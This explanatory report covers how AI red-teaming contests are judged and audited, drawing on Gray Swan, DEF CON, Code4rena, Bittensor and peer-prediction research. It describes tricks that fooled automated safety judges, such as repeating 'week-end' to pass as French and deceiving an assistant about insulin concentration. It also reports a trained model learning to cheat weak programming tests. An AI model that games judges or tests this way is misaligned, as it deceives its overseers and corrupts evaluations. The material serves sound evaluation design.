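### How participants got past the automated judges

Even if an attack works every time, somebody has to decide whether it counts as a break. Gray Swan's spring 2025 challenge was a demanding test of automated judges. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, and Gray Swan recorded over 62,000 breaks.

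Depending on the scenario, a conventional program, a group of language models or both judged the submission. The program checked facts such as whether the assistant had used a particular tool. For questions that needed interpretation, three language models read the whole conversation and decided by majority vote. If the models rejected a submission, the participant could appeal a limited number of times per day, first to a stronger AI model and then to the UK AI Security Institute's staff.

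Majority voting works well against random mistakes. If each of the three models wrongly accepted 1% of failed attempts, and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority would wrongly accept only about 0.03%. But all three models applied the same criteria, so a gap in the criteria could lead them all to accept the same failed attempt.

Zou and colleagues looked through some of the recorded breaks by hand and found several that shouldn't have counted:

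- One scenario required the assistant to write in French, which its instructions forbade. A participant asked it to repeat "week-end" 100 times. The word exists in French, and the repetition made the answer long enough to pass.
- Another required the assistant to knowingly overcharge for insulin, which it wasn't allowed to sell for more than $35 a vial. A participant convinced it that the vials were ten times as concentrated, so that $350 seemed like a fair price. A program can check the price and the quantity, but not whether the assistant knew it was doing wrong.
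- Other scenarios required the assistant to produce forbidden material, such as copyrighted song lyrics, that the participant hadn't supplied. Some participants had supplied it in disguise, for example in another language or a code, and the judges didn't always notice.

Replays wouldn't have exposed any of these, because the assistant would probably respond the same way again. The conversations were genuine but wrongly judged. Zou and colleagues give these as examples and don't estimate how many of the 62,000 breaks had similar problems.

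The researchers filtered the contest's attacks with a stricter judge before turning them into a benchmark for testing other models. The judge's instructions ruled out content that the participant had supplied in any form, and harmful actions that the assistant took because somebody had deceived it. The judge had to check each criterion separately and give a score from 1 to 10, choosing the lower score when in doubt. A conversation that met all the criteria, but not extremely clearly, could score at most 3.

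The researchers then selected up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 4,700. The other 57,000 or so weren't necessarily bad, because with 22 models and 44 scenarios, the limit of five capped the benchmark at 4,840.

Such a strict judge suits a benchmark better than a contest. A benchmark has thousands of attacks, so throwing out a borderline one makes little difference, but in a contest the same decision would leave Mara unpaid for work that met the published rules. An organiser could instead use the strict judge to decide which accepted breaks a person should look at before payment.

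By contrast, in the later contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, Gray Swan used a program to check the assistant's actions in 39 of the 41 scenarios. Only the other two relied entirely on a language model for judging. This was possible because most scenarios involved a specific harmful action, such as opening a garage door, which a program can recognise more easily than a scam email or a song lyric.

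The language model judge also no longer received the attacker's text. This stops participants from addressing the judge directly in their attacks, although they may still be able to influence it through what the assistant writes. Without the attack, however, the judge can't check whether the participant supplied the forbidden content. That would have been a serious weakness in the 2025 challenge, but it matters less when the contest is mainly about actions.

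### What happens when people can keep trying

A judge that seems accurate can still make many mistakes in a large contest. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts. If a participant submits 100 failed attempts and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one payment is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even if the participant doesn't understand how the judge works.

The judges in Dziemian and colleagues' contest rejected almost 59,000 submissions. If they had also wrongly accepted 1% of all failed attacks, about 600 of the 8,648 recorded breaks, or 7%, would have been false. The 1% is only an assumption, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

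Requiring more than one success protects against the judge's random errors. If the organiser replays each attack five times and pays if the judge accepts any of the runs, a worthless attack has a 5% chance of earning money, which is higher than if it were judged once. Requiring the judge to accept at least three of the five runs cuts that chance to about one in 100,000. But Mara's attack, which works 10% of the time, would then pass less than 1% of the time, even with a perfect judge.

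Participants also learn from the judge's decisions. Once somebody discovers that a repeated French word counts as French, the same trick will probably fool the judge every time instead of 1% of the time, and it would pass all five replays too.

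## How reliable is review by peers and experts?

Human reviewers can judge whether a result means anything. Automated judges accepted an answer that repeated "week-end" 100 times, but a person reading it would know that the assistant wasn't really writing in French. However, human reviewers are slow, they disagree with one another, and some profit from the verdict.

Severity, realism and originality all need this kind of judgement. A replay can show that Mara's review produces a 90% voucher, but somebody has to decide whether that is worse than an assistant revealing a customer's address. They also have to decide whether a real bakery would let its assistant read a 3,000-word review, and whether Mara found a new weakness or only reworded a well-known attack.

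Review takes time and money, and it shows reviewers how to exploit flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A reviewer who reads Mara's attack could enter it in another contest or sell it. Adding reviewers can improve the verdict, but it also gives more people the chance to misuse the attack.

### Expert review at DEF CON

In August 2024, the DEF CON hacking conference hosted Generative Red Team 2, a two-day event with cash prizes for finding flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, was meant to block harmful answers. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 prize pool. The reviewers came mainly from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation.

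A "flaw" meant any case where OLMo didn't match its model card, which describes the model's abilities and limitations. For example, the card claimed that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single bad answer doesn't contradict that claim, so reviewers asked for statistics.

Suppose a participant asks 20 such questions and the model answers two, a failure rate of 10%. A model that really refuses 95% of the time would fail at least twice in 26% of such tests. If the model answers 20 out of 200, the failure rate is still 10%, but a model that met the 95% claim would fail at least that often in only about 0.3% of tests.

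These calculations assume that the participant reports every question. Someone who asked 2,000 questions and reported only the worst 200 could make almost any model look bad. The organisers logged every prompt and answer to prevent this. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match the logged data. McGregor and colleagues don't say how many there were or whether the participants were dishonest, but they would bar such participants from a commercial programme. That seems harsh for anyone who had only misread the results.

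Reviewers saved time by starting with quick checks and fully reviewing only the reports that passed. They returned most reports after the quick check, usually because the report showed one example of a known problem. If a quick check takes two minutes, a full review takes 30 minutes and one report in five passes the check, 200 reports take about 27 hours to review instead of 100.

The organisers also changed the prizes during the event. On the first day they added a $50 prize for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. The smaller prize kept beginners interested, but participants could mass-produce jailbreaks to collect it, and 200 of these prizes would have used up the entire prize pool. The organisers stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks at the end of that day. One security engineer who relied heavily on jailbreaks had benefited from the $50 prize and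 was frustrated by the change, but went on to produce stronger reports and earned $2,350.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a first-hand account by the winner of the prize for best single submission. The winner's first successful attack switched between languages, including Japanese and Korean. After reviewers suggested improvements, the winner added statistics and received a bounty. The next day, the organisers required all submissions to be in English because reviewers had trouble grading the other languages. This made the reviewers' verdicts more reliable, but it also excluded the kind of weakness the winner had just found.

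The winning submission asked OLMo for legal help with laws that didn't exist, and OLMo confidently described them. After seeing eight such prompts, the reviewers asked for 20, and the participant wrote 12 more. An earlier version had used common legal misconceptions, which meant reading each answer closely to see whether it was wrong. Any summary of an invented law was false, so even a reviewer with no legal training could recognise the failure.

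Few submissions are that easy to check. Whether an answer is harmful can depend on why the user wants it, and people in different countries disagree about what is offensive or illegal. The panel could consult legal experts, but McGregor and colleagues think it coped partly because the participants were all hackers with similar interests. They suggest that a developer who can't assess reports about some use of a model should consider prohibiting that use.

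Reviewing the reports also revealed a mistake by the organisers. They had set WildGuard to re-prompt OLMo with instructions to refuse, instead of replacing its answer with a guaranteed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier. Replaying the attacks on the same system would have repeated the error.

### Would another reviewer reach the same verdict?

*From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) examined 9,942 public reports from HackerOne's software bug bounties and found similar reports with different outcomes. The study suggests that reviewers' perceptions and the reporter's reputation may influence decisions. It doesn't give an error rate for reviewers, because similar reports can describe different bugs and companies choose which reports to publish. But the possible influence of reputation is a reason to hide the participant's name until the reviewer has reached a verdict.

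The study also tested whether language models could predict the reviewers' decisions. GPT-5 and two other models did well on valid reports but often accepted invalid ones, though newer models may do better. Using a model with the same tendency as a first filter would save an organiser little time, because most of the invalid reports would still reach a person.

### What appeals can and can't correct

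In a hypothetical program, 1,000 people each submit an attack, and 200 of the attacks are valid. The judge rejects 20 of the valid attacks and accepts 40 of the invalid ones. All 20 people whose valid attacks were rejected appeal, and the appeal panel upholds 18 of their appeals. None of the 40 people paid by mistake appeals.

Appeals can even make false acceptances more common. The judge correctly rejected 760 attacks, and some of those participants will appeal too, either because they honestly disagree or because they have nothing to lose. If half of them appeal and the panel wrongly upholds 5% of their appeals, it creates 19 more false acceptances:

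| | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Before appeals | 20 | 40 |
| After appeals | 2 | 59 |

Limiting the number of appeals reduces this problem, but someone whom the judge wronged several times may then be unable to appeal every decision. The limit also doesn't affect the original 40. If the prize pool is fixed, rivals have a reason to challenge those 40, but letting them see one another's submissions exposes the attacks to more people.

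### Peer judging at Code4rena

Code4rena ran contests in which participants looked for security flaws in blockchain software. It announced on May 13, 2026 that it would close, according to ThreatCluster's *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Clients After Platform Shutdown* (2026). Its rival Immunefi took on its clients and researchers, as AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena's 'wardens'* (2026) reports. Code4rena's last rules are still useful because they covered peer judging in unusual detail, although they don't show how often the judges were right.

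Under those rules, one judge decided whether each submission was valid, how severe it was and whether it duplicated another. Code4rena chose judges from participants who had found at least three high-severity flaws, and paid them a share of the prize pool. Until April 2025, other participants, called validators, first sorted submissions from people with poor or short track records. The judge didn't look at anything a validator had marked as spam, so one validator's mistake could keep a valid report from being judged.

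The judge's decision about duplicates had a large effect on pay. A high-severity flaw was worth 10 shares of the pot if only one person reported it. If *n* people did, each received:

shares per person = 10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ *n*

| People who reported the flaw | Shares per person | Total shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 7.23 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 5.22 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 2.32 |

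The best report on each flaw also earned a 30% bonus. In an example from Code4rena, the only person to report one flaw earned about $4,799, while a full-credit report on another flaw of the same severity, which 19 people reported, earned about $17.

Code4rena designed the formula partly to discourage Sybil accounts. If Mara is the only person to find a flaw and reports it from two accounts, she gets a total of 8.5 shares instead of 10. The protection weakens if someone else also finds the flaw. With one account, Mara gets 4.25 shares, and so does the other finder. With two accounts, she gets a total of 4.82 and the other finder gets 2.41. These figures ignore the bonus and assume that the value of a share barely changes. Code4rena rejected reports that looked like direct copies, so using two accounts would work only if the judge thought her reports were independent.

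Two reports were duplicates if a reasonable fix for one would also stop the other. This test is harder to apply to AI models than to ordinary software, where a programmer can usually point to the faulty lines of code. Nobody can say in advance whether training a model to resist Mara's review would reliably stop that review, let alone a rival's.

Participants who had verified their identity had 48 hours to comment on the judge's provisional decisions. They could clarify their evidence but not add to it. Newcomers and people with poor records could comment only once, while those with good records could comment as often as they liked. The judge's decision after the comment period was final, though Code4rena's senior staff oversaw the judges' work.

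Most participants could comment only on their own submissions, so they could mainly correct false rejections. A trusted group with good records could also challenge other people's submissions, so they could catch false acceptances too. This group saw submissions early and had to keep them confidential. If a contest covered software already in use, Code4rena kept the attacks secret by hiding all submissions from participants and normally skipping the comment period, even though this removed a check on the judge.

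Judges could have conflicts of interest. Someone who had competed in a contest could still judge it, but they and any team they belonged to had to give up their winnings from it. This removed the direct financial motive, though a judge might still favour a friend. Code4rena's *Code of Conduct* required people to disclose conflicts and either step aside or give up their awards, but this relied on their honesty.

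Code4rena's owner, the security company Zellic, had a different kind of conflict of interest. It ran its own AI tool on the software in every contest, and participants earned nothing for flaws that the tool also found. Zellic benefited from showing how much its tool could find, though it saved no money because the prize pool was fixed.

In Code4rena's separate bug bounties, the client usually judges the reports. A client who pays for each valid finding has a reason to reject some. Participants could appeal, but Code4rena needed the client's permission to appoint an independent judge.

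### How Bittensor combines scores

Bittensor can't rely on one trusted judge, so it combines the scores of many validators. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes this method, Yuma Consensus. It gives each validator influence in proportion to its stake, the tokens deposited by the validator or its supporters. It then finds the stake-weighted median, the score with half of the stake on either side, and lowers scores that are too far above it. Miners receive tokens according to the adjusted scores, and validators earn more if they stay close to the consensus.

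Suppose two validators each hold 30% of the stake and score a miner 0.1, while a third holds 40% and scores it 0.9. The stake-weighted median is 0.1, so the third validator can't raise the miner's reward alone. If the third validator held 55% of the stake, the median would be 0.9, and the other two would earn less for disagreeing, even if they were right.

This system measures agreement, which isn't the same as accuracy. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents reviewed a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. All of them endorsed it, including some instructed to look for reasons to reject it, but a single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

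Agreement among reviewers is good evidence only when they make their mistakes independently. If five independent reviewers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99% of the time. If four of them instead copy the fifth, the majority is right only 90% of the time, even though all five always agree.

Validators have a reason to copy each other's scores because testing miners costs money and they are paid for matching the consensus. Lui and Sun call this "weight copying" but don't measure how common it is. Keeping scores secret until everyone has submitted would make copying harder, but a validator could still reuse the previous round's scores if miners' performance changes slowly.

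Validators can also collude by agreeing on false scores in advance. They need a majority of the stake to control the median score, and a few wallets often held that much. Lui and Sun analysed daily records from 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 12, 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority.

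Those figures include miners' wallets. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held a median of 66%. Bittensor changed its token system the day after the data ends, so the concentration may be different now. One person can own several wallets, which would make the true concentration higher. The study shows how few people would have needed to collude, but it doesn't show that anybody did. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI.

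They also found that validators' rewards followed stake more closely than performance. The correlation with stake was about 0.80–0.95 in most subnets, compared with about 0.50 for performance. But performance here meant how closely a validator's scores matched everyone else's, so the data can't show whether the validators were accurate.

An outsider who thinks that miners are collecting tokens unfairly can complain. *Dealing with Subnet Exploits*, an undated plan that probably predates the 2025 change, explains how Crucible Labs, a Bittensor validator, would respond. The accuser has to provide evidence, and the subnet's owner investigates. If the owner confirms the problem, Crucible Labs expects the owner to pause new registrations, which stops token payments to everyone in the subnet until the problem is fixed. Honest miners lose income too, and the owner loses the 18% share of new tokens,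 which is a reason to dismiss the complaint. If the owner dismisses it despite good evidence and doesn't pause registrations, Crucible Labs says it would withdraw its support from the subnet.

### Can paying for agreement produce honest reviews?

Suppose the bakery contest asks two people to review each submission separately, and pays both whenever they give the same answer. Half of the submissions are valid, and each reviewer is right 90% of the time after reading carefully. They agree if both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree 82% of the time. But if both always say "valid" without reading the submissions, they agree every time and earn more than careful reviewers, even though half their answers are wrong.

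Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a correction that needs no correct answers. It belongs to a field called peer prediction, which studies how to reward honest reports by comparing them with other people's. The organiser gives each reviewer several submissions, at least one of which they share, and calculates:

score = agreement on the same submission − agreement on different submissions

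For the second part, the organiser takes one reviewer's answer about one submission and the other's answer about an unrelated submission. Two careful reviewers each say "valid" half the time, so their answers about different submissions match 50% of the time. Their average score is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. Two reviewers who always say "valid" agree just as often on unrelated submissions as on shared ones, so they score zero:

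| What both reviewers do | Same submission | Different submissions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully and answer honestly | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Always say "valid" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Toss separate coins | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A lazy reviewer with a careful partner also averages zero, because their answers match by luck equally often on the shared submission and on the unrelated pair. Individual scores vary a lot, though. If the organiser uses one shared submission and one unrelated pair, a careful reviewer scores 1 in 41% of cases, 0 in 50% and −1 in 9%, so the organiser should average many scores before judging anyone.

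The reward for careful work shrinks when valid submissions are rare. If each reviewer is right with probability *p* and a fraction *v* of submissions are valid, the average score is:

score = 2 × (2*p* − 1)² × *v* × (1 − *v*)

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, about one submission in eight succeeded. At that rate, reviewers who are right 90% of the time would average 0.14 points per submission instead of 0.32. If a reviewer values the effort of reading a submission at $1, the organiser would have to pay more than $7 per point to make the work worthwhile, instead of just over $3.

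Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work pays at least as well as any other stable arrangement between reviewers. Their proof assumes that reviewers are right more than half the time when they try, make mistakes independently of one another, and don't know who else is reviewing the same submission. It also assumes that the submissions look alike before anyone examines them. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) add in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* that each reviewer should see the submissions in random order.

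Reviewers should also have no other stake in the verdict, which is a problem when participants review their rivals. In Gray Swan's example of $15,000 split among 3,000 breaks, rejecting one rival's break would add less than a cent to the payout for each of the others. But if only the first valid attack wins $25,000, a competing reviewer has a much stronger reason to reject it, and no likely review payment could offset that.

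The original method handles only yes-or-no answers, while severity usually has several levels. A reviewer who rates an attack 1 out of 5 can expect the other reviewer to say 1 or 2. Both reviewers can raise their own scores by agreeing to report every 2 as a 1, which loses useful information. Shnayder and colleagues checked 104 questions that students on online courses had used to grade one another's work, with 325,523 assessments. The simple extension of the method to several grades was safe from this merging for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with more.

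Their solution is to treat two different grades as a match if they tend to occur together, such as a 1 and a 2. Reviewers then gain nothing by merging grades, but for about half of the questions, merging some grades could still pay as well as honest reporting.

Some collusion still works even with yes-or-no answers. Shnayder and colleagues repeat a warning from other researchers that reviewers might coordinate on something other than the quality of the work. For example, two reviewers could both say "valid" whenever a submission is longer than average. If half the submissions are longer, the reviewers agree every time on the same submission and half the time on different ones. Their score is 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50, higher than the 0.32 they would get for reviewing honestly.

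Reviewers can do this without planning it. If both paste every submission into the same chatbot and copy its verdict, they will also score about 0.50, whether or not the verdicts are correct, as long as the chatbot gives the same answer each time and labels about half of the submissions valid.

Researchers disagree about how much lazy agreement matters in practice, because it was a problem in some experiments but not in others. They also disagree about how to prevent it. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that if each submission has even a small chance of going to a trusted reviewer, honest work is essentially the only stable arrangement, but their model doesn't allow for shared clues such as length. The researchers who warned about those clues recommend randomly checking some answers against the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh had considered such checks, but thought an organiser would need so many that most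 of the effort would be wasted.

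## How many submissions need to be audited?

The number of audits an organiser needs depends on their purpose. A few dozen random audits can reveal whether fakes make up a noticeable share of a large batch, but measuring that share takes hundreds or thousands. The number needed to deter cheating depends mostly on how much a cheater would lose if caught.

### Measuring fakes and catching them

To catch fakes, an organiser should audit the submissions that are most suspicious or pay the most. Suppose each check costs $3 in reviewer time. If a submission pays $5 and has a 10% chance of being fake, the expected loss is 50 cents, so checking it costs more than it saves. If a submission pays $500 and has a 2% chance of being fake, the expected loss is $10, so it is worth checking.

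An organiser who wants to know how common fakes are needs to audit a random sample of submissions. Take the earlier example of 10,000 submissions, of which 500 are fake, and a detector that flags 450 of the fakes and 475 honest submissions. Auditing everything flagged would show the organiser that at least 4.5% of submissions are fake. But the organiser still couldn't tell whether the 9,075 unflagged submissions contain 50 fakes or 5,000. If cheats learn to evade the detector, the audits will find fewer fakes and cheating will seem to have declined.

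*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US Internal Revenue Service audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and separately audits suspicious returns to recover money. The researchers used past audits to simulate auditing only the returns likely to recover the most, with a model estimating the rest. The estimates were substantially biased, but including even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias. The drawback is that the people audited at random have mostly done nothing wrong.

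An organiser can combine the two kinds of audit by recording each submission's chance of selection. To estimate the total number of fakes, it counts each one found as 1 divided by that chance. Suppose the organiser audits all 925 flagged submissions and 500 of the others at random, and finds three fakes among the 500. Each unflagged submission had about a 1 in 18 chance of selection, so the three fakes count as about 54. Adding the 450 flagged fakes gives an estimate of 504, close to the true 500. A purely random sample of 1,425 submissions would take as much work but catch only about 71 fakes, and its estimate would have nearly twice the margin of error.

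*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI training experiment in which targeted audits prevented far more cheating than random ones. A model was learning to cheat on programming problems by exploiting a weak test, and the researchers could apply a stricter check to only a third of the solutions that passed. When they started with the problems where the fewest attempts had passed, cheating fell to almost zero. With random checks, 36–56% of attempts late in training were still cheats. The targeted audits worked because uncaught cheats on those problems had the most influence on what the model learned. Unlike the model, people can notice which submissions the organiser audits and cheat on the others, so an organiser should keep some audits random.

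### How many random checks are enough?

If 5% of a large batch is fake, each randomly chosen submission has a 95% chance of being honest. As with repeated replays, the chances multiply:

chance of finding at least one fake = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

If 5% of submissions are faked, checking 59 at random gives a just over 95% chance of finding at least one fake. That chance is almost the same whether the batch has 10,000 submissions or a million. If the organiser finds no fakes, the true rate is probably below 5%, but it could still be 2% or 3%.

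This assumes that every check is accurate. If a reviewer recognises only 80% of fakes, each check has a 4% chance of finding one, and the organiser needs 74 checks. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of honest submissions as fake, 59 checks of an entirely honest batch have a 45% chance of flagging at least one.

Measuring the rate of fakes takes more checks than detecting that there are some. Three fakes in 59 checks would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 14%. Under 2018 US government guidelines, which Henderson and colleagues cite, agencies were to estimate improper payments to within three percentage points. For a rate near 5%, that takes about 200 random checks, and getting within one point takes about 1,800.

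### How likely must a cheat be to get caught?

Suppose a break pays $100. Finding a real one takes $60 worth of work, while faking one takes $1. An honest participant makes $40. A cheat makes $99 if the fake succeeds, but has a chance *q* of getting caught, which means losing the $100 reward and a further amount *L*:

average profit from faking = 99 − *q* × (100 + *L*)

Honesty pays at least as well when this is no more than $40, so:

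*q* ≥ 59 ÷ (100 + *L*)

If audits are accurate and random, *q* is simply the share of submissions that the organiser audits. The table shows the work involved for 10,000 submissions, at five minutes per audit:

| Further loss if caught (*L*) | Share to audit | Number of audits | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 59% | 5,900 | 492 |
| $100 | 29.5% | 2,950 | 246 |
| $400 | 11.8% | 1,180 | 98 |
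| $5,800 | 1% | 100 | 8 |

If audits miss some fakes, the organiser has to divide the share of submissions to audit by the detection rate. When audits catch 80% of fakes and *L* is $400, the organiser must audit 14.75% of submissions instead of 11.8%. If audits catch only half and *L* is zero, the required share is 118%, so cheating would pay more than honest work even if the organiser audited every submission.

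The calculation also assumes that honest work always succeeds, which is unrealistic in red-teaming. If $60 of honest effort produces a break only 75% of the time, the average profit is $15 instead of $40, and the required chance of getting caught rises to 84 ÷ (100 + *L*), or 16.8% when *L* is $400. Honest work loses money below a 60% success rate, and audits can't change that. They can still make faking less attractive than quitting, but this takes a 19.8% chance of getting caught.

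All this assumes that participants know the odds of getting caught and care only about their average earnings. It will take less to deter someone who overestimates those odds and more to deter someone who feels sure of getting away with cheating.

### What does a cheat have to lose?

Disposable accounts push *L* towards zero. If the platform bans an account that cost 50 cents, its owner loses 50 cents and opens another. Immediate payment has a similar effect because a cheat can withdraw each reward before an audit exposes the next fake. If the platform pays for a submission before auditing it, the cheat keeps that $100 too, and no number of audits will deter cheating unless the platform can take something else from the cheat.

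Deposits raise *L* directly. Delayed payment can do the same without asking anyone for money in advance. If Mara has four unpaid $100 rewards and would forfeit them for cheating, her *L* is $400.

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) applies this idea to a proposed market where people earn money by running AI models on their own computers. The market would hold each payment for seven days, and a worker caught cheating would lose everything still pending. If audits catch 90% of cheats, about one audit per worker every three days would be enough, with a twofold safety margin. The rate is the same whether the worker does 200 jobs a day or 20,000, because a busier worker has more unpaid earnings at stake. New accounts have almost nothing at stake, so the market would audit their early jobs intensively.

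The arrangement works less well for red-teaming, because someone who submits one break a week never has more than one reward pending during a seven-day delay. If cheating gains the full value of the payment, as Lin and Zhang cautiously assume, even auditing every submission wouldn't deter that person without a deposit. A longer delay would help, but honest participants would also have to wait longer for their money.

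A large deposit can also lose its effect over time. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, studied systems that take part of a provider's deposit after each detected cheat. They found that existing systems passed a test based on a single round but failed when cheating could continue. Suppose a platform takes half of the remaining deposit each time, starting from $800. The penalties fall from $400 to $200 and then $100, so the chance of getting caught needed to deter a fake rises from 11.8% to 19.7% and then 29.5%. A platform that kept auditing 11.8% of submissions would deter the first fake but not the second. In this example, making participants restore the full deposit before submitting again would keep the required chance at 11.8%.

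The penalty mattered in Li and colleagues' training experiment too. Targeted audits worked when a caught cheat scored worse than an ordinary failure, but were no better than random audits when it scored the same. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for verifying AI outputs, includes cheap "light audits", in which a few randomly chosen verifiers repeat a provider's published computation. These audits carry no penalty themselves, but they could deter cheating if a bad result led to a formal challenge, in which the provider can lose its deposit.

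### What happens to honest people who fail an audit?

Large penalties save reviewers' time, but they are dangerous when audits make mistakes. Suppose audits catch 90% of fakes and wrongly condemn 5% of the honest submissions they examine. An honest participant now risks the same loss as a cheat, so the condition becomes:

share to audit ≥ 59 ÷ [(0.90 − 0.05) × (100 + *L*)]

With *L* at zero, the organiser must audit 69% of submissions, and about 35 in every 1,000 honest submissions wrongly lose the $100 reward. With *L* at $400, the organiser audits only 14%, and about seven in 1,000 wrongly lose $500. The total loss per 1,000 honest submissions is about $3,470 in both cases, but the larger penalty concentrates it on fewer people. Some of them may be unable to afford it, and the risk may deter other honest people from taking part.

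Better audits reduce the harm more than changing the penalty does. If a second reviewer with the same error rates must independently confirm each finding that a submission is fake, the pair will catch 81% of fakes and wrongly reject only 0.25% of honest submissions. With *L* at $400, the organiser would have to audit slightly more submissions, about 14.6%, but the number of honest people penalised would fall from seven in 1,000 to fewer than one. The benefit would be smaller if both reviewers tended to misunderstand the same unusual attacks.

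Lin and Zhang similarly conclude that if honest workers will accept losing at most 1% of their income to false accusations, and audits catch 90% of cheats, the audits can wrongly flag no more than 0.9% of honest jobs as cheating. Above that, no audit rate both deters cheating and keeps honest workers. Their model includes only lost money, but a false accusation can also damage a worker's reputation.

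### Why do reviewers stop checking?

Audits also work only if reviewers actually check the submissions. If checking a submission takes $1 worth of effort and the organiser pays a $10 bonus for each fake found, a reviewer breaks even when 10% of submissions are fake. At 5%, each check earns an average of 50 cents, so the reviewer does better by approving everything unread. Audits that deter cheating make fakes rarer, which gives reviewers even less reason to look for them, and cheating becomes profitable again once they stop.

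This is a version of the "verifier's dilemma", which Luu, Teutsch, Kulkarni and Saxena described in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015). According to Truebit, a verification project Teutsch founded, the paper challenged the assumption that everyone in a blockchain network is honest and argued that participants may lack a reason to verify blocks they didn't create. Checking these blocks is unpaid and takes time away from the race to earn the next reward.

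The problem also occurs in practice. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) attributes a July 2015 split in the Bitcoin network to the dilemma. One blockchain node operator surveyed in *Defining DLT Immutability* (2025) said that they don't review new code and assume, without ever confirming it, that some other operators do.

Teutsch and Reitwießner explain that paying for every check rewards people for saying they checked, while paying only for errors found won't attract people who expect to find none. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that when cheating is rare enough, a reviewer who reports only success or failure does best by reporting success without checking.

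Truebit's solution was to create errors deliberately. In its 2017 design, whoever performs a computation prepares a correct answer and a wrong one. About once in every 1,000 tasks, a random draw requires them to publish the wrong answer, and anyone who reports it wins a jackpot. Checkers can't tell a deliberate error from a real one until they have decided whether to challenge the answer. If a check costs $1, the jackpot has to be at least $1,000 to make checking worthwhile. The paper estimated that the scheme would cost 5 to 50 times as much as the computation.

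### Planted checks

A red-teaming organiser can use the same idea by mixing submissions with known answers, including planted fakes, into each reviewer's queue. Suppose a reviewer spends $1 per check and earns $10 for each fake found. If almost none of the other submissions are fake, about one in ten submissions must be a planted fake for the reviewer to break even. Adding a $10 penalty for each planted fake missed would lower that to one in twenty. Truebit's rate of one in 1,000 would be too low for a small contest, since a reviewer of 200 submissions would have an 82% chance of never seeing a planted fake.

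The organiser should also plant valid submissions, or reviewers could protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful. Planted items have to look ordinary, or reviewers will check only those. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for verifying AI computation, tries to ensure this by sending test jobs in the same format as real ones.

Planted checks can expose reviewers who seem reliable only because most of the work is good. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested two AI reviewers on six sound sets of evidence about computer networks and 24 altered versions, each with one visible defect. Both reviewers accepted all 30, so they would have had perfect scores if tested only on the sound evidence. A simple rule-based checker rejected all 24 altered versions, but the researchers had written it to find those defects.

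Organisers shouldn't dismiss a reviewer for one mistake, because even a careful reviewer who recognises 90% of fakes has a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten planted ones. Suspending reviewers only after four misses in ten would remove about 1% of careful reviewers and everyone who approved everything. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) simulated fines for auditors who disagreed with the majority. When the fines were too low, auditors who were right only 65% of the time still made money. The researchers warn that excessive fines would discourage honest auditors from taking difficult cases.

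### Spot-checking on Bittensor

On some Bittensor subnets, validators occasionally reproduce a piece of a miner's work and compare the results. *Generative Adversarial Mining on Decentralized Networks* (Quinque, Brady and Cruz, 2026) calls this spot-checking and says it requires tasks with reproducible results. For example, miners on the Data Universe subnet collect social media posts, and validators collect some of the same posts to see whether they match. This lets validators oversee far more data than they could collect themselves. Quinque and colleagues, who work for the subnet's developer, Macrocosmos, put the miners' output at 250 million records a day.

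Failed checks reduce a miner's pay more than proportionally. According to Macrocosmos' *Data Universe Incentive Mechanism*, each miner has a credibility rating based on the share of recently checked data that was valid. The subnet raises this rating to the power of 2.5 and multiplies the miner's score by the result. A miner who fakes a tenth of their data can expect a rating of about 90%, and would keep about 77% of their score. A miner with a rating of 50% would keep only 18%.

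Another subnet, IOTA, pays miners to help train AI models. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes validators who each follow a randomly assigned miner and re-run part of the miner's work. In red-teaming, a failed re-run shouldn't count as proof of faking, because a real attack can fail by chance.

Spot checks on miners don't ensure that validators do their own work. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), by Opentensor, the organisation behind the network, reports that some validators copied others' scores and earned as much as honest ones, or more. It also simulates hiding scores temporarily to make copying less profitable. Even when scores were hidden for almost 23 hours, a copier still earned at least as much as the typical validator on 10 of the 30 subnets tested.

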